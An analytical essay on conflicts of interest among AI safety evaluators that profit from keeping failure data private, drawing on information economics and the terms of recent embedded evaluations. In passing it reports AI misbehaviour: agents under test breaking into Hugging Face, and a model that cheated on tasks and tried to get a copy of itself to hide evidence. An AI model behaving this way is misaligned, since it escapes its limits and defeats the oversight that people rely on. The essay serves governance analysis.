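# Conflicts of interest when AI safety evaluators profit from keeping failure data private

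## What do AI evaluators sell, and what is failure data?

A third-party AI evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests an AI system or checks the developer's claims about its safety. Some evaluators are nonprofits funded by donations. Others are companies that charge for tests, and some of these also sell protective software, monitoring, certificates or insurance. All of them collect failure data, which are records of how AI systems went wrong in use or in tests. These records earn the most money when few others have them, but they prevent the most harm when every developer and user whose system has the same weakness knows about it. An evaluator that sells products or services may therefore keep the records private. It may also be too lenient when it evaluates a paying client or its own product.

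Either problem can occur without the other. A firm can give its client an accurate report and tell nobody else about a flaw found in half the models on the market. Another firm can publish all its transcripts but give the client a more favorable verdict than they justify.

AI evaluation is part of a wider trade called AI assurance, which tests, audits and certifies AI systems so that others can rely on them. Definitions vary. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) follows accounting in using "audit" only for a check on results, mostly after release, that looks for breaches of a norm. Assurance, as the paper defines it, includes audits but also examines how the developer built the system, continues throughout the product's life and aims to improve the system. The paper calls for outsiders to do this work because a company's own staff have a conflict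 of interest. That is a good reason, but an outsider paid by the developer has a conflict too. An assurer that spends years helping a client improve its systems also moves towards self-review, which means judging a product or control it supplied itself.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that over 524 companies operate in the British assurance market and employ an estimated 12,500 people. Their gross value added (the value of what they produce, less what they spend on other firms' goods and services) was about £1.01 billion in 2024. The government thinks this could pass £18.8 billion by 2035, growing about 30% a year, if the barriers to wider use of AI fall. Third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the total, so these figures are a poor measure of independent evaluators alone. The government also acknowledges that the quality of the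 market's products and services is unclear, and cites a World Privacy Forum finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may rely on metrics that could do harm. Buyers who cannot judge a test have to trust the evaluator, so the evaluator's other interests matter to them.

### One engagement, step by step

Developers usually decide whether and when to give an evaluator access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, writes that developers may engage outside assessors at whatever times and depths are likely to produce a meaningful result. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in some detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

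Before the work starts, OpenAI reviews the people Transluce proposes to send and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and desks. For six weeks from early December 2026, the team has access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. It can read the models' raw chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before answering. It also sees selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a system is safe enough. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

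Transluce's team records data to answer how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by a trick that defeats its purpose). The useful records are cases where a model misbehaved and the test missed it. Transluce will also keep and publish a list of the access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined.

OpenAI receives the report before release. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any result about internal-only models. Transluce may tell the public if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete version and hears disputes that the two sides cannot settle at lower levels.

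The published terms do not settle who owns the notes and transcripts after testing. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) let some testers retain the right to use their work product, while others get that right back from OpenAI as a licence. Either way, they may use it for research and education but not commercially.

Other engagements give evaluators deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement that gives "employee-like" access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents. Transluce expressly rejects that description for its own pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working within OpenAI for four months, with the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. For METR's *Frontier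 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR wrote each of them a private report. METR wrote the public version only after the companies had approved which non-public facts it could include.

Some evaluation work is lighter. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it deliberately retrained the model for harm to see how dangerous it could become. It asked outsiders to criticise that method, since few of them had the computing power to repeat it. For other releases, OpenAI has had biologists try their own scenarios on a model without safeguards and score how much it would help a novice. Evaluators in such jobs come away with opinions and survey answers, and with far less data than Transluce's team will see.

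### Where the money comes from

The most direct way for evaluators to earn money is to charge a fee for testing. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as free use of its models, though some decline it. The company says that no payment depends on the result. When the company being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator, the arrangement is called a client-pays model, or issuer-pays in the credit rating industry. Large contractors also take on evaluations alongside their other work. Anthropic has engaged the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, as Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026).

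Grants and donations support the nonprofits, which have different rules about whose money they accept. METR relies on donations from foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies, but it does use "significant free tokens" from them (tokens are the units of text developers use to bill for their models). According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also declines donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Transluce accepts donations from such employees. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Anthropic employees supplied 32% of its revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees 6%, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. The developers themselves gave nothing. The policy would let Transluce charge a developer for an evaluation if it disclosed the payment, but by November 2026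 it had not charged any developer.

So the term "nonprofit" covers both a lab that refuses donations from developers' employees and another that got well over a third of its income from them. An article in Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small for the demand, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund. Governments add a little funding, such as the £11 million the British government has set aside for new assurance methods.

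Evaluators can also earn money from protective products, such as guardrails and monitoring software. A guardrail is software placed around a model to block or flag harmful inputs, outputs or actions, while monitoring software watches what a system does and raises an alarm. Apollo Research, known for its studies of scheming (an AI system's covert pursuit of aims its developers do not share), used to operate under a nonprofit sponsor. In January Apollo Research (2026) announced its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a company that may make profits but commits itself to a stated public purpose. It argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet demand at scale. Venture investors provided seed money, philanthropy still pays for some of the research and policy work, and the company reserved a board seat for a director independent of itself and its funders. It now sells Watcher, a monitor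 for AI coding agents. Watcher also produces failure data, because it logs what customers' agents do wrong. The company says in *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) that it intends to publish regularly from its monitoring work.

Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, is also a public benefit corporation. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and sells a platform that customers use to improve and monitor their models. Its shareholders include Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, which took part in the 2025 funding round described in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Goodfire raised a further $150 million in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Goodfire Raises $150 Million to Better Understand AI*.

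Security firms combine the two businesses more directly. Lakera, which the security company Check Point agreed to buy in 2025, has sold both attack testing (Lakera Red) and a guardrail (Lakera Guard). Gray Swan AI likewise offers automated attacks on models and a filter to stop such attacks.

The other products are certificates, insurance and data. The British Standards Institution offers a service that checks algorithms and datasets against technical standards. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, maintains a standard for AI agents and ties insurance to it. Cybersecurity firms have long sold subscriptions to feeds of newly discovered attacks, and a firm that tests AI models could sell the same thing. Of all these sources of income, subscriptions depend most clearly on exclusivity, because customers would stop paying for a feed they could read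 for free.

### Kinds of failure data

Failure data includes records of incidents, in which an AI system caused harm, and near misses, in which it could have. It also includes successful attacks in tests and the losses that insurers pay for. These records differ considerably in their value and in the harm that publishing them could cause.

| Kind of record | What it contains | Value to the holder | Danger in publishing it |
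|---|---|---|---|
| Attack recipe | The exact input or steps that defeat a safeguard | High while the flaw is open and rivals do not know it | High until developers fix the flaw, since anyone can copy the steps |
| Account of an incident or near miss | What the system did, why, and what stopped it | Moderate; it reveals which controls fail in real use | Usually low without names and technical detail |
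| Failure count | How often a system failed, and in how many attempts | Moderate; it lets buyers compare systems and supports sales claims | Low for security, but it can hurt the developer's reputation |
| Insured loss | What a failure cost, and which controls were in place | High and lasting for anyone who prices insurance | Low for security, but it may identify the customer |

An attack recipe loses most of its value as soon as the developer repairs the model. Loss records become more valuable as they accumulate, because one claim is little help in predicting the next, but several thousand let an insurer set a price that a newcomer cannot match. A vendor who publishes a failure count without the number of attempts discloses almost nothing, since ten successful attacks out of twenty indicate a very different system from ten out of a million.

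The danger column matters for any argument about disclosure. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold working instructions for exploiting an unfixed flaw, but a poor reason to withhold a product's failure rate or the average cost of a claim.

### Conflict of interest, and three reasons for secrecy

The standard account of conflict of interest comes from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson's *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), which is about doctors and medical researchers. A professional's primary interests come with the job, such as the patient's health or the validity of a study. Secondary interests include income, reputation and family. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to influence judgement about a primary one more than it should.

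On this account, a conflict of interest is a feature of someone's situation, and having one is not misconduct. Thompson did not object to secondary interests themselves, since doctors must earn a living. The problem is how much they influence a decision, which outsiders can seldom see. If one evaluator passes a weak system by honest mistake and another does so to keep the client, their reports could read the same. Rules on conflicts therefore apply to everyone in the situation, without accusing anyone of misconduct. Thompson graded conflicts by how likely the secondary interest is to sway the judgement and how much harm would follow if it did.

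An AI evaluator's primary interest is a correct judgement of the system. Fees, shares and product sales are the obvious secondary interests, and the rules the field has proposed for itself mostly address these. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluators, asks that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer and accept no reward that depends on their findings. Anthropic adds that they should hold no equity in the company.

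Personal ties can also create conflicts of interest. METR investigated a July 2026 episode in which OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that the appointment came after the investigation had ended. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the nonprofit evaluators as a group are entangled with the industry and with charities of the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic movement much concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. One of his examples is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who earlier advised Transluce. Dattani is also a co-founder of AIUC. All this is good evidence of conflicts in Thompson's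 sense, but it is not evidence that anyone altered a finding. Establishing that would require comparing the findings with the underlying records.

Thompson's scheme applies easily to slanted judgement. It applies less well to withheld data, because an evaluator may have a duty to give its client an accurate report but no duty to share the contents with anyone else. Much of the dispute over private failure data depends on the unresolved question of whether evaluators also have a duty to strangers whom the same failure could hurt.

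Hoarding means withholding failure data that others could use to prevent harm, in order to profit from having it exclusively. A firm would be hoarding if it found a prompt that defeats a dozen companies' models, updated its own guardrail to block the prompt, and warned none of those companies so that its guardrail would look better than its rivals'. Client confidentiality and security secrecy are different. Transluce is not allowed to publish what it learns about OpenAI's internal-only models because OpenAI made that a condition of access. Anthropic keeps some safety information from the public because malicious actors could use it, and an evaluator with no commercial stake might do the same.

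One record can fall under all three. The firm with the prompt could truthfully say that publishing it would help attackers and that its contract forbids disclosure, and still want the sales. One way to tell the motives apart is to see whether the firm publishes once a reason for secrecy no longer applies. If the client has consented and the developers have fixed the flaw, neither confidentiality nor security explains further silence.

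## When does keeping failure data secret pay better than sharing it?

An evaluator that keeps failure data secret after confidentiality and security no longer justify it probably profits from the secrecy. How much it profits depends on how information differs from other goods. Many firms can use the same failure record without using it up, and sending it to one more reader costs almost nothing. If a hospital learns which prompt makes its chatbot give out patients' details, it can block that prompt, and a thousand other hospitals can do the same at no loss to the first.

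The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that if knowledge can be copied for free, it does the most good when everyone can have it for free. But its owner can charge for it only while others lack it. Publishing it lowers the price to about zero, and a single sale may do the same, because the buyer can pass it on at little or no cost. Patents protect some inventions, though Arrow doubted that any law could fully protect something as intangible as information, since using it tends to reveal it. Nobody can patent the fact that a model fails on a certain input, so an evaluator has to rely on secrecy and contracts.

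Information is also hard to sell because of a problem now known as Arrow's information paradox. Buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. Someone selling a developer information about a serious flaw in its model has to describe the flaw to prove that it is serious. Arrow expected buyers to judge information by the average value of similar information in the past, which favours sellers with a track record. The paradox is probably one reason evaluators sell subscriptions, or build what they know into a guardrail, instead of selling information about individual flaws. A customer can check that a guardrail stops attacks without learning which attacks the vendor knows about.

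Most of the benefit of sharing failure data goes to people who don't pay the evaluator for it. When an evaluator publishes a failure, every company using the same model can protect itself, and so can those companies' customers.

### A worked example

An invented case shows how these features combine. A newly found failure threatens 100 deployers (companies that use an AI model in their own products). Each can expect to lose $10,000 from it over the next year, and a fix costs each $1,000. Twenty of the deployers are clients of the evaluator that found the failure, and each pays it $6,000 for protection. If the evaluator publishes the failure, these clients could apply the fix themselves, so the fee falls to $2,000, which they still pay for the convenience. Publishing also improves the evaluator's reputation, which is worth $30,000 in new business. The cost of serving the clients is the same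 either way, so it can be left out.

The evaluator earns 20 × $6,000 = $120,000 if it keeps the data secret and 20 × $2,000 + $30,000 = $70,000 if it publishes. Under secrecy, the 80 deployers who are not clients each lose $10,000 that a $1,000 fix would have prevented, so their avoidable loss is 80 × $9,000 = $720,000.

Secrecy pays better whenever

number of clients × fall in the fee > value of the added reputation.

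In the example, the evaluator would earn $80,000 from selling protection if it kept the data secret, against a reputation gain worth $30,000 if it published. With only seven clients, the protection income would fall to $28,000, and the evaluator would publish. A nonprofit that sells no protection has no such income to lose, so any gain in reputation is enough reason to publish. The number of non-clients is not in the formula, so the evaluator would make the same choice whether there were 80 or 80,000 of them.

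The 80 non-clients could in principle pay the evaluator to publish the failure data. It would want a little over $50,000, or about $625 from each non-client to avoid a $9,000 loss. But each is better off if the other 79 pay, and most do not know that the data exists.

So far the evaluator has found the failure for free. Suppose instead that the search costs $100,000. The table omits fees because they only move money from clients to the evaluator, and its total cost excludes the reputation gain.

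| What happens | Evaluator's profit | Clients' losses and fixes | Non-clients' losses and fixes | Total cost, including the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody searches | $0 | $200,000 | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Evaluator searches and keeps the failure secret | $20,000 | $20,000 | $800,000 | $920,000 |
| Evaluator searches and publishes | −$30,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 | $200,000 |

If a law forced the evaluator to publish for free, the evaluator would stop searching, because the search would lose it $30,000. All 100 deployers would then be exposed, which is worse than secrecy. The evaluator would resume the search for any payment above $30,000. If it may choose whether to publish, the payment has to exceed $50,000, to cover the $30,000 and the $20,000 profit it would make from secrecy. Either payment is small compared with the $720,000 that publication saves.

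Arrow described the same dilemma, in which free access ensures the best use of knowledge but "provides no incentive for investment in research". He concluded that the government, or some other body not governed by profit and loss, would have to finance research, but admitted that such a body would struggle to decide how much to spend. The calculations above are easy because the numbers are invented, but a real funder would have to guess the value of flaws that nobody has found yet.

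### Sellers of software flaws

Economists took up this problem in the early 2000s, when companies began to buy software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) compares two kinds of intermediary. One is a profit-seeking monopolist modelled on iDefense, a company that paid people for the flaws they found and passed the information to its subscribers. The other is modelled on CERT, a US response team that neither paid finders nor charged users, and shared the information with everyone.

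In Kannan and Telang's model, a well-meaning finder and a hacker race to discover a single flaw. Each has some chance of finding it without trying and can raise that chance through costly effort. If the hacker finds it first, everyone suffers an attack. If the finder does, the intermediary warns its subscribers. Users differ in how much they would lose in an attack, and they subscribe only if the loss they expect to avoid is greater than the fee. Under the model's assumed spread of losses, the intermediary's most profitable fee prices out two-thirds of users, so a seller can leave most people unprotected even when it has the capacity to protect them.

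The worst outcome in the model occurs when the seller leaks flaws. Once its subscribers are protected, the seller can release a flaw without safeguards. Hackers then attack everyone else, which makes subscriptions more valuable and lets the seller raise its fee. Kannan and Telang found that users almost always do worse under a seller that leaks than under the free public body. This can hold even when volunteers never report flaws (γ = 0) and the public body has nothing to announce.

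A seller that keeps quiet does less harm. It outperforms the free public body when γ is low, because its payments lead people to report flaws they would not have reported for free. The payments also discourage the hacker, who is less likely to win the race. When volunteers already report many flaws, the free body does better, because the seller's extra discoveries no longer make up for the people priced out by its fee. As long as γ is not too high, the best arrangement in the model is a public body that pays finders and then tells everyone, which is equivalent to the payment in the worked example.

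Kannan and Telang had no data and left empirical testing to future work. In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2012) later examined two years of security alerts and found that disclosure through paid markets slowed the spread of attacks on a flaw, lowered the risk of attack and reduced the number of attempts. This counts against the fear that such markets mostly help attackers. It offers much less support to a firm that never discloses, because the study covered flaws that the markets did disclose.

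### Would competitors share with each other?

Companies that defend their own systems could buy failure data from a seller or swap what they learn with each other. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two such companies. Each spends money to reduce its chance of a breach and shares anywhere from none to all of its security knowledge.

If an outside body sets and enforces the fractions, both companies' total costs fall, because neither has to pay for everything it knows. Security may go up or down. In one of the paper's numerical examples, sharing lets a company cut its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units, but its chance of a breach rises slightly, from about 0.185% to 0.194%, because it takes most of the benefit as savings.

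If each company decides for itself how much to share, both share nothing. Suppose the first company shares more. The second can then spend less on its own security, so it has less knowledge to share in return. The first company gains no protection from sharing and receives less help, so it would have done better not to share. The same reasoning applies to the second company.

Gordon and colleagues reached this result while assuming that neither company gains when the other suffers a breach, an assumption they made to separate free-riding from ordinary rivalry. It fits vendors of AI guardrails poorly, because they may win customers when a competitor's product fails in public. Their motive to withhold data should therefore be stronger than in the model. As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues propose charging each member of a sharing group for the other members' actual losses and paying back a fixed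 sum equal to the losses expected under full sharing. Each member then has a reason to treat the others' losses as its own. The group would need to verify every loss and know how well each member's defences work, which seems a lot to ask of rival AI firms.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) finds conditions under which competitors share voluntarily. In its model, two competing firms choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set prices. Sharing is risky because the information may leak and frighten customers. The paper mentions Next Generation Software Services, which broke with CERT in 2003 after claiming that CERT had passed the company's findings to third parties. But sharing can also make customers more confident in both firms' products. If it does, the firms share some of what they know, though never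 all of it.

Closer competition then leads to more sharing, because shared security information increases demand for the rival's product. This lets the rival charge more, so the first firm is under less pressure to cut its own price. Larger firms also share more, since they earn the benefit on more sales. The firms still share less than would maximise their joint profits, and even that level of sharing is below what would be best for society. The incentive to share weakens if shared information lowers the rival's cost per sale, because the rival can then undercut the firm that helped it.

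The result depends on whether one firm's sharing increases demand for the other's product. Gal-Or and Ghose find that both firms share nothing if it reduces that demand. Sharing by one chatbot developer may well increase demand for the others' products, since a disaster at one company could put customers off all of them. A guardrail vendor's main selling point is that it stops attacks its competitors miss, so sharing those attacks would weaken its advantage. An evaluator with a product to sell looks more like the guardrail vendor than the chatbot developer.

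Researchers have measured the effects of this kind of rivalry among the "take-down" companies that banks hire to remove phishing sites, which are fake web pages that steal customers' passwords. The companies thought they removed sites within hours, but Richard Clayton and Tyler Moore, then both at Cambridge, measured average lifetimes of a few days. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* explains that the companies shared their lists of fake sites with the researchers but not with one another. Moore compared the lists of two large companies, each with roughly 50 to 100 banks as clients. More than a third of the pages impersonating banks were unknown to the company hired to protect the bank, according to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*.

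Shostack + Friends (2008), a security blog, quotes the researchers' estimate that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk. They called their method rough and ready, and the figure covers only those two companies' lists. This is still an unusually clear case of hoarding, because secrecy could hardly have kept the addresses from attackers, who had set up the sites themselves. Hoarding isn't inevitable among competing security firms, since antivirus companies share their data. *AI Security Priorities*, a 2026 research agenda, describes AI companies as more like the take-down firms, learning about failures in isolation and sharing the lessons inconsistently.

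### Where AI failures break the models' assumptions

Kannan and Telang assume that a flaw affects one product and that warning a user is enough to protect them. Gordon and colleagues treat each company's breach as a separate event. AI systems differ from both descriptions, and not all of the differences are reasons to publish failure data.

Many companies build AI products by adapting one of a small number of general models, called base models. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that adapted models inherit weaknesses from their base models. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also describe universal flaws, which affect many AI systems. Someone who finds one has to report it to each affected company, since recipients do not pass reports on by default. Each disclosure can protect more people when systems share weaknesses.

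If all 100 deployers rent the same model, the evaluator also has an option that is missing from the worked example. It could privately tell the developer, who might fix the failure for everyone without alerting attackers. This could be the safest choice, but it is probably the least profitable, because clients would no longer need to pay for protection against that failure and the evaluator would not even get public credit.

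Fixes carry over to other systems less well than Kannan and Telang assume. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that a jailbreak's success on a second model depends on how strong it is and how similar the two models are internally. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that even models trained in the same way can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. If weaknesses vary this much, a fix developed for one system may do little for another. Suppose all 80 non-clients each spend $1,000 on the published fix and it works for only 20 of them. The benefit of publication then falls from $720,000 to $120,000, which is still more than the evaluator gives up.

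Publishing a failure can also inform attackers. Kannan and Telang describe CERT's practice of contacting the software's maker about a patch and waiting before announcing a flaw, but some weaknesses in AI models have no complete patch. Suppose publication triples the expected loss of any non-client who does not apply the fix, from $10,000 to $30,000. Publication then reduces the non-clients' total costs only if at least 56 of the 80 apply it. If fewer do, secrecy is better for the non-clients as a group, though the evaluator also wants it for its own reasons. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants at a workshop on AI risk similarly said that sharing can improve preparedness but too much detail can help people misuse a system. They also thought that companies without legal protection may have strong reasons to suppress what they find.

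Competing developers are another audience for failure data. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that can publish proof of a dangerous capability. Publication lets defenders protect themselves, but a competitor may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. Advanced laboratories lose the most from this, so they report less often. Within a certain range in the model, doubling a laboratory's total return from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one sets off a faster race, so total acceleration quadruples.

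Ding's laboratories are developers reporting on their own work, but an evaluator's report on a client's model could send the same signal, which gives the client a reason to forbid publication. A funder who paid the $50,000 in the worked example might therefore cause some extra racing as well as extra safety. Reports about an ordinary chatbot leaking customer data should carry little of this risk, because they reveal almost nothing about which developer is ahead.

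### The case for exclusivity

The best argument for letting evaluators keep their data exclusive is that somebody has to pay for the search for flaws. In the worked example, a secretive evaluator leaves society $80,000 better off than no evaluator, and its 20 clients are safe. A rule against secrecy without replacement funding would remove that benefit. It might still look like a success because there would be no hoarded records, even though the flaws would remain. Public and charitable money could replace the lost income, but so far there is too little of it.

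A guardrail vendor that spends heavily on finding attacks has to recover the cost from its customers. If it must share each attack immediately, a competitor with no research staff can block the same attacks and charge less. The first vendor may then cut back on research, and both products will get worse as attackers invent new methods. Companies in other trades commonly keep data private for similar reasons. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that insurers have historically kept loss data private when they think it gives them a pricing advantage.

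Secrecy can also protect people directly, because attackers find it harder to get around a filter when they do not know which attacks it recognises. Clients may be more willing to show testers their worst failures if they trust the testers to keep them private. Kannan and Telang's result for scarce volunteers also favours a seller that does not leak. Volunteers may well be scarce for some of the most serious flaws in advanced AI systems, since finding them can take privileged access and a lot of computing power.

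All of this supports paying for the discovery of failures, and some of it supports delaying publication, but it does much less to justify keeping a failure secret indefinitely. Suppose the losses and fees in the worked example are spread evenly over twelve months, and the evaluator gains the same amount from its reputation whenever it publishes. If it publishes after four and a half months, it collects $70,000 in fees and gains $30,000 from its reputation, which together exactly cover the cost of the search. The non-clients lose $300,000 while they wait, but the fix then saves them $420,000 over the rest of the year.

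Left to itself, the evaluator would wait longer to publish, because it would earn the most ($150,000 before the cost of the search) by charging the full fee all year and publishing on the last day, when the information is no longer much use to anyone. A vendor can therefore publish a large archive of old attacks while keeping new ones secret.

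## Who keeps AI failure data from the public today?

In most documented cases, AI developers keep the failure data private. They decide what outside evaluators may see, and their contracts often let them remove or block parts of what evaluators publish. Evaluators and the companies that buy AI products also keep some material private, but much less is known about either. No AI evaluator has been publicly documented withholding failure data for profit, but this is only mildly reassuring because hardly anyone outside these firms could discover it.

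### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results. According to METR, the two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the post for confidential information and intellectual property but would not interfere with its conclusions about safety. METR reports that it did not change any conclusions or soften its tone because of the review.

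OpenAI's legal rights went further than the informal understanding. METR could freely publish anything based only on information that was public by then, but OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The published results were unflattering. METR detected more cheating by the model than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. It was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a human expert's work) that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and above 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of its figures a robust measurement.

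METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that an OpenAI model was not far ahead of others. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Conclusions that rested on material supplied by OpenAI were the ones the company could most easily have blocked. The episode is evidence that OpenAI let bad news out on this occasion, but METR had no right to insist on its release.

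### What the contracts forbid

In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, "confidential information" includes the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the contract. An evaluator bound by that definition may therefore be unable to tell the public which clause prevents it from speaking. The evaluator also needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing.

Anything an evaluator learns by using a non-public model is confidential, and a model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the proposed publication date. A finding about an early version of a model may therefore become easier to publish after the launch, but not if OpenAI only ever uses the model internally. One more permissive excerpt ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial work on generally available models without approval.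 The excerpts are examples from OpenAI's agreements, so a given evaluator may not be bound by all of them.

These terms make it hard for an evaluator to profit from secrecy because they bar commercial use. A guardrail seller that tested an unreleased OpenAI model, for example, could not build what it learned into its product. But the excerpts contain no exception that would let an evaluator warn another developer whose model has the same flaw. The permissive excerpt lets an evaluator use information it developed independently, but only if the people who developed it never had access to OpenAI's information, and a small firm may not have anyone without that access who can do the work.

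### Publication terms in the embedded assessments

OpenAI's embedded assessments, which began with agreements announced in November 2026, give evaluators clearer rights to explain what they had to leave out. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's summary of its terms. The table compares Apollo's terms with Transluce's and with METR's June evaluation.

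| | METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo Research pilot | Transluce pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's control over the report | Approves the post and can block conclusions that depend on non-public information | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Special restriction | None described beyond the non-disclosure agreement | What employees say in discussions needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | No published results about internal-only models |
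| What the evaluator can reveal about the limits | METR described OpenAI's rights in its post | Apollo can explain how redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions | Transluce can report refused access and restrictions that meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Attestation means that OpenAI formally confirms a statement. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off during part of a training run. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it weakens the assessment. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company decide whether to confirm accounts that would embarrass it.

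Under Apollo's redaction terms, OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it looks bad, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind it. The public might then learn that OpenAI's monitors miss certain kinds of misbehaviour without learning which kinds. Readers would have to trust Apollo's finding without seeing the evidence, and another developer could not use the report to check its own monitors.

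Transluce's main restriction covers unreleased models, which some evaluators worry about most. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks of losing control of a model may arise while the developer is using it internally, long before release. It gives July's attack on Hugging Face as an example of an incident that tests of the finished model could not have caught. Other developers will not see what Transluce finds in unreleased models.

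The remaining two assessors have different jobs. According to the OpenAI announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which also sells tools for inspecting models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, though it too will publish findings as the work proceeds. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

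Anthropic promised embedded evaluators before OpenAI did, and METR's "employee-like" access at Anthropic is broader than Transluce's at OpenAI. But broader access does not guarantee freedom to publish, since an evaluator who sees more of a company's secrets also has more that it must keep private. Some important findings seem to reach the public anyway. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites a recent METR report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development, which alarmed people in the field.

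### Withholding by limiting access

A developer does not need to redact failures that outsiders never see, which is why most criticism of OpenAI's programme has been about access. On September 12, 2026, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but the November agreements offered less.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches them, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss problems with one another. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, had been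 the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and they have a procedure for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but does not think it fulfils Altman's promise.

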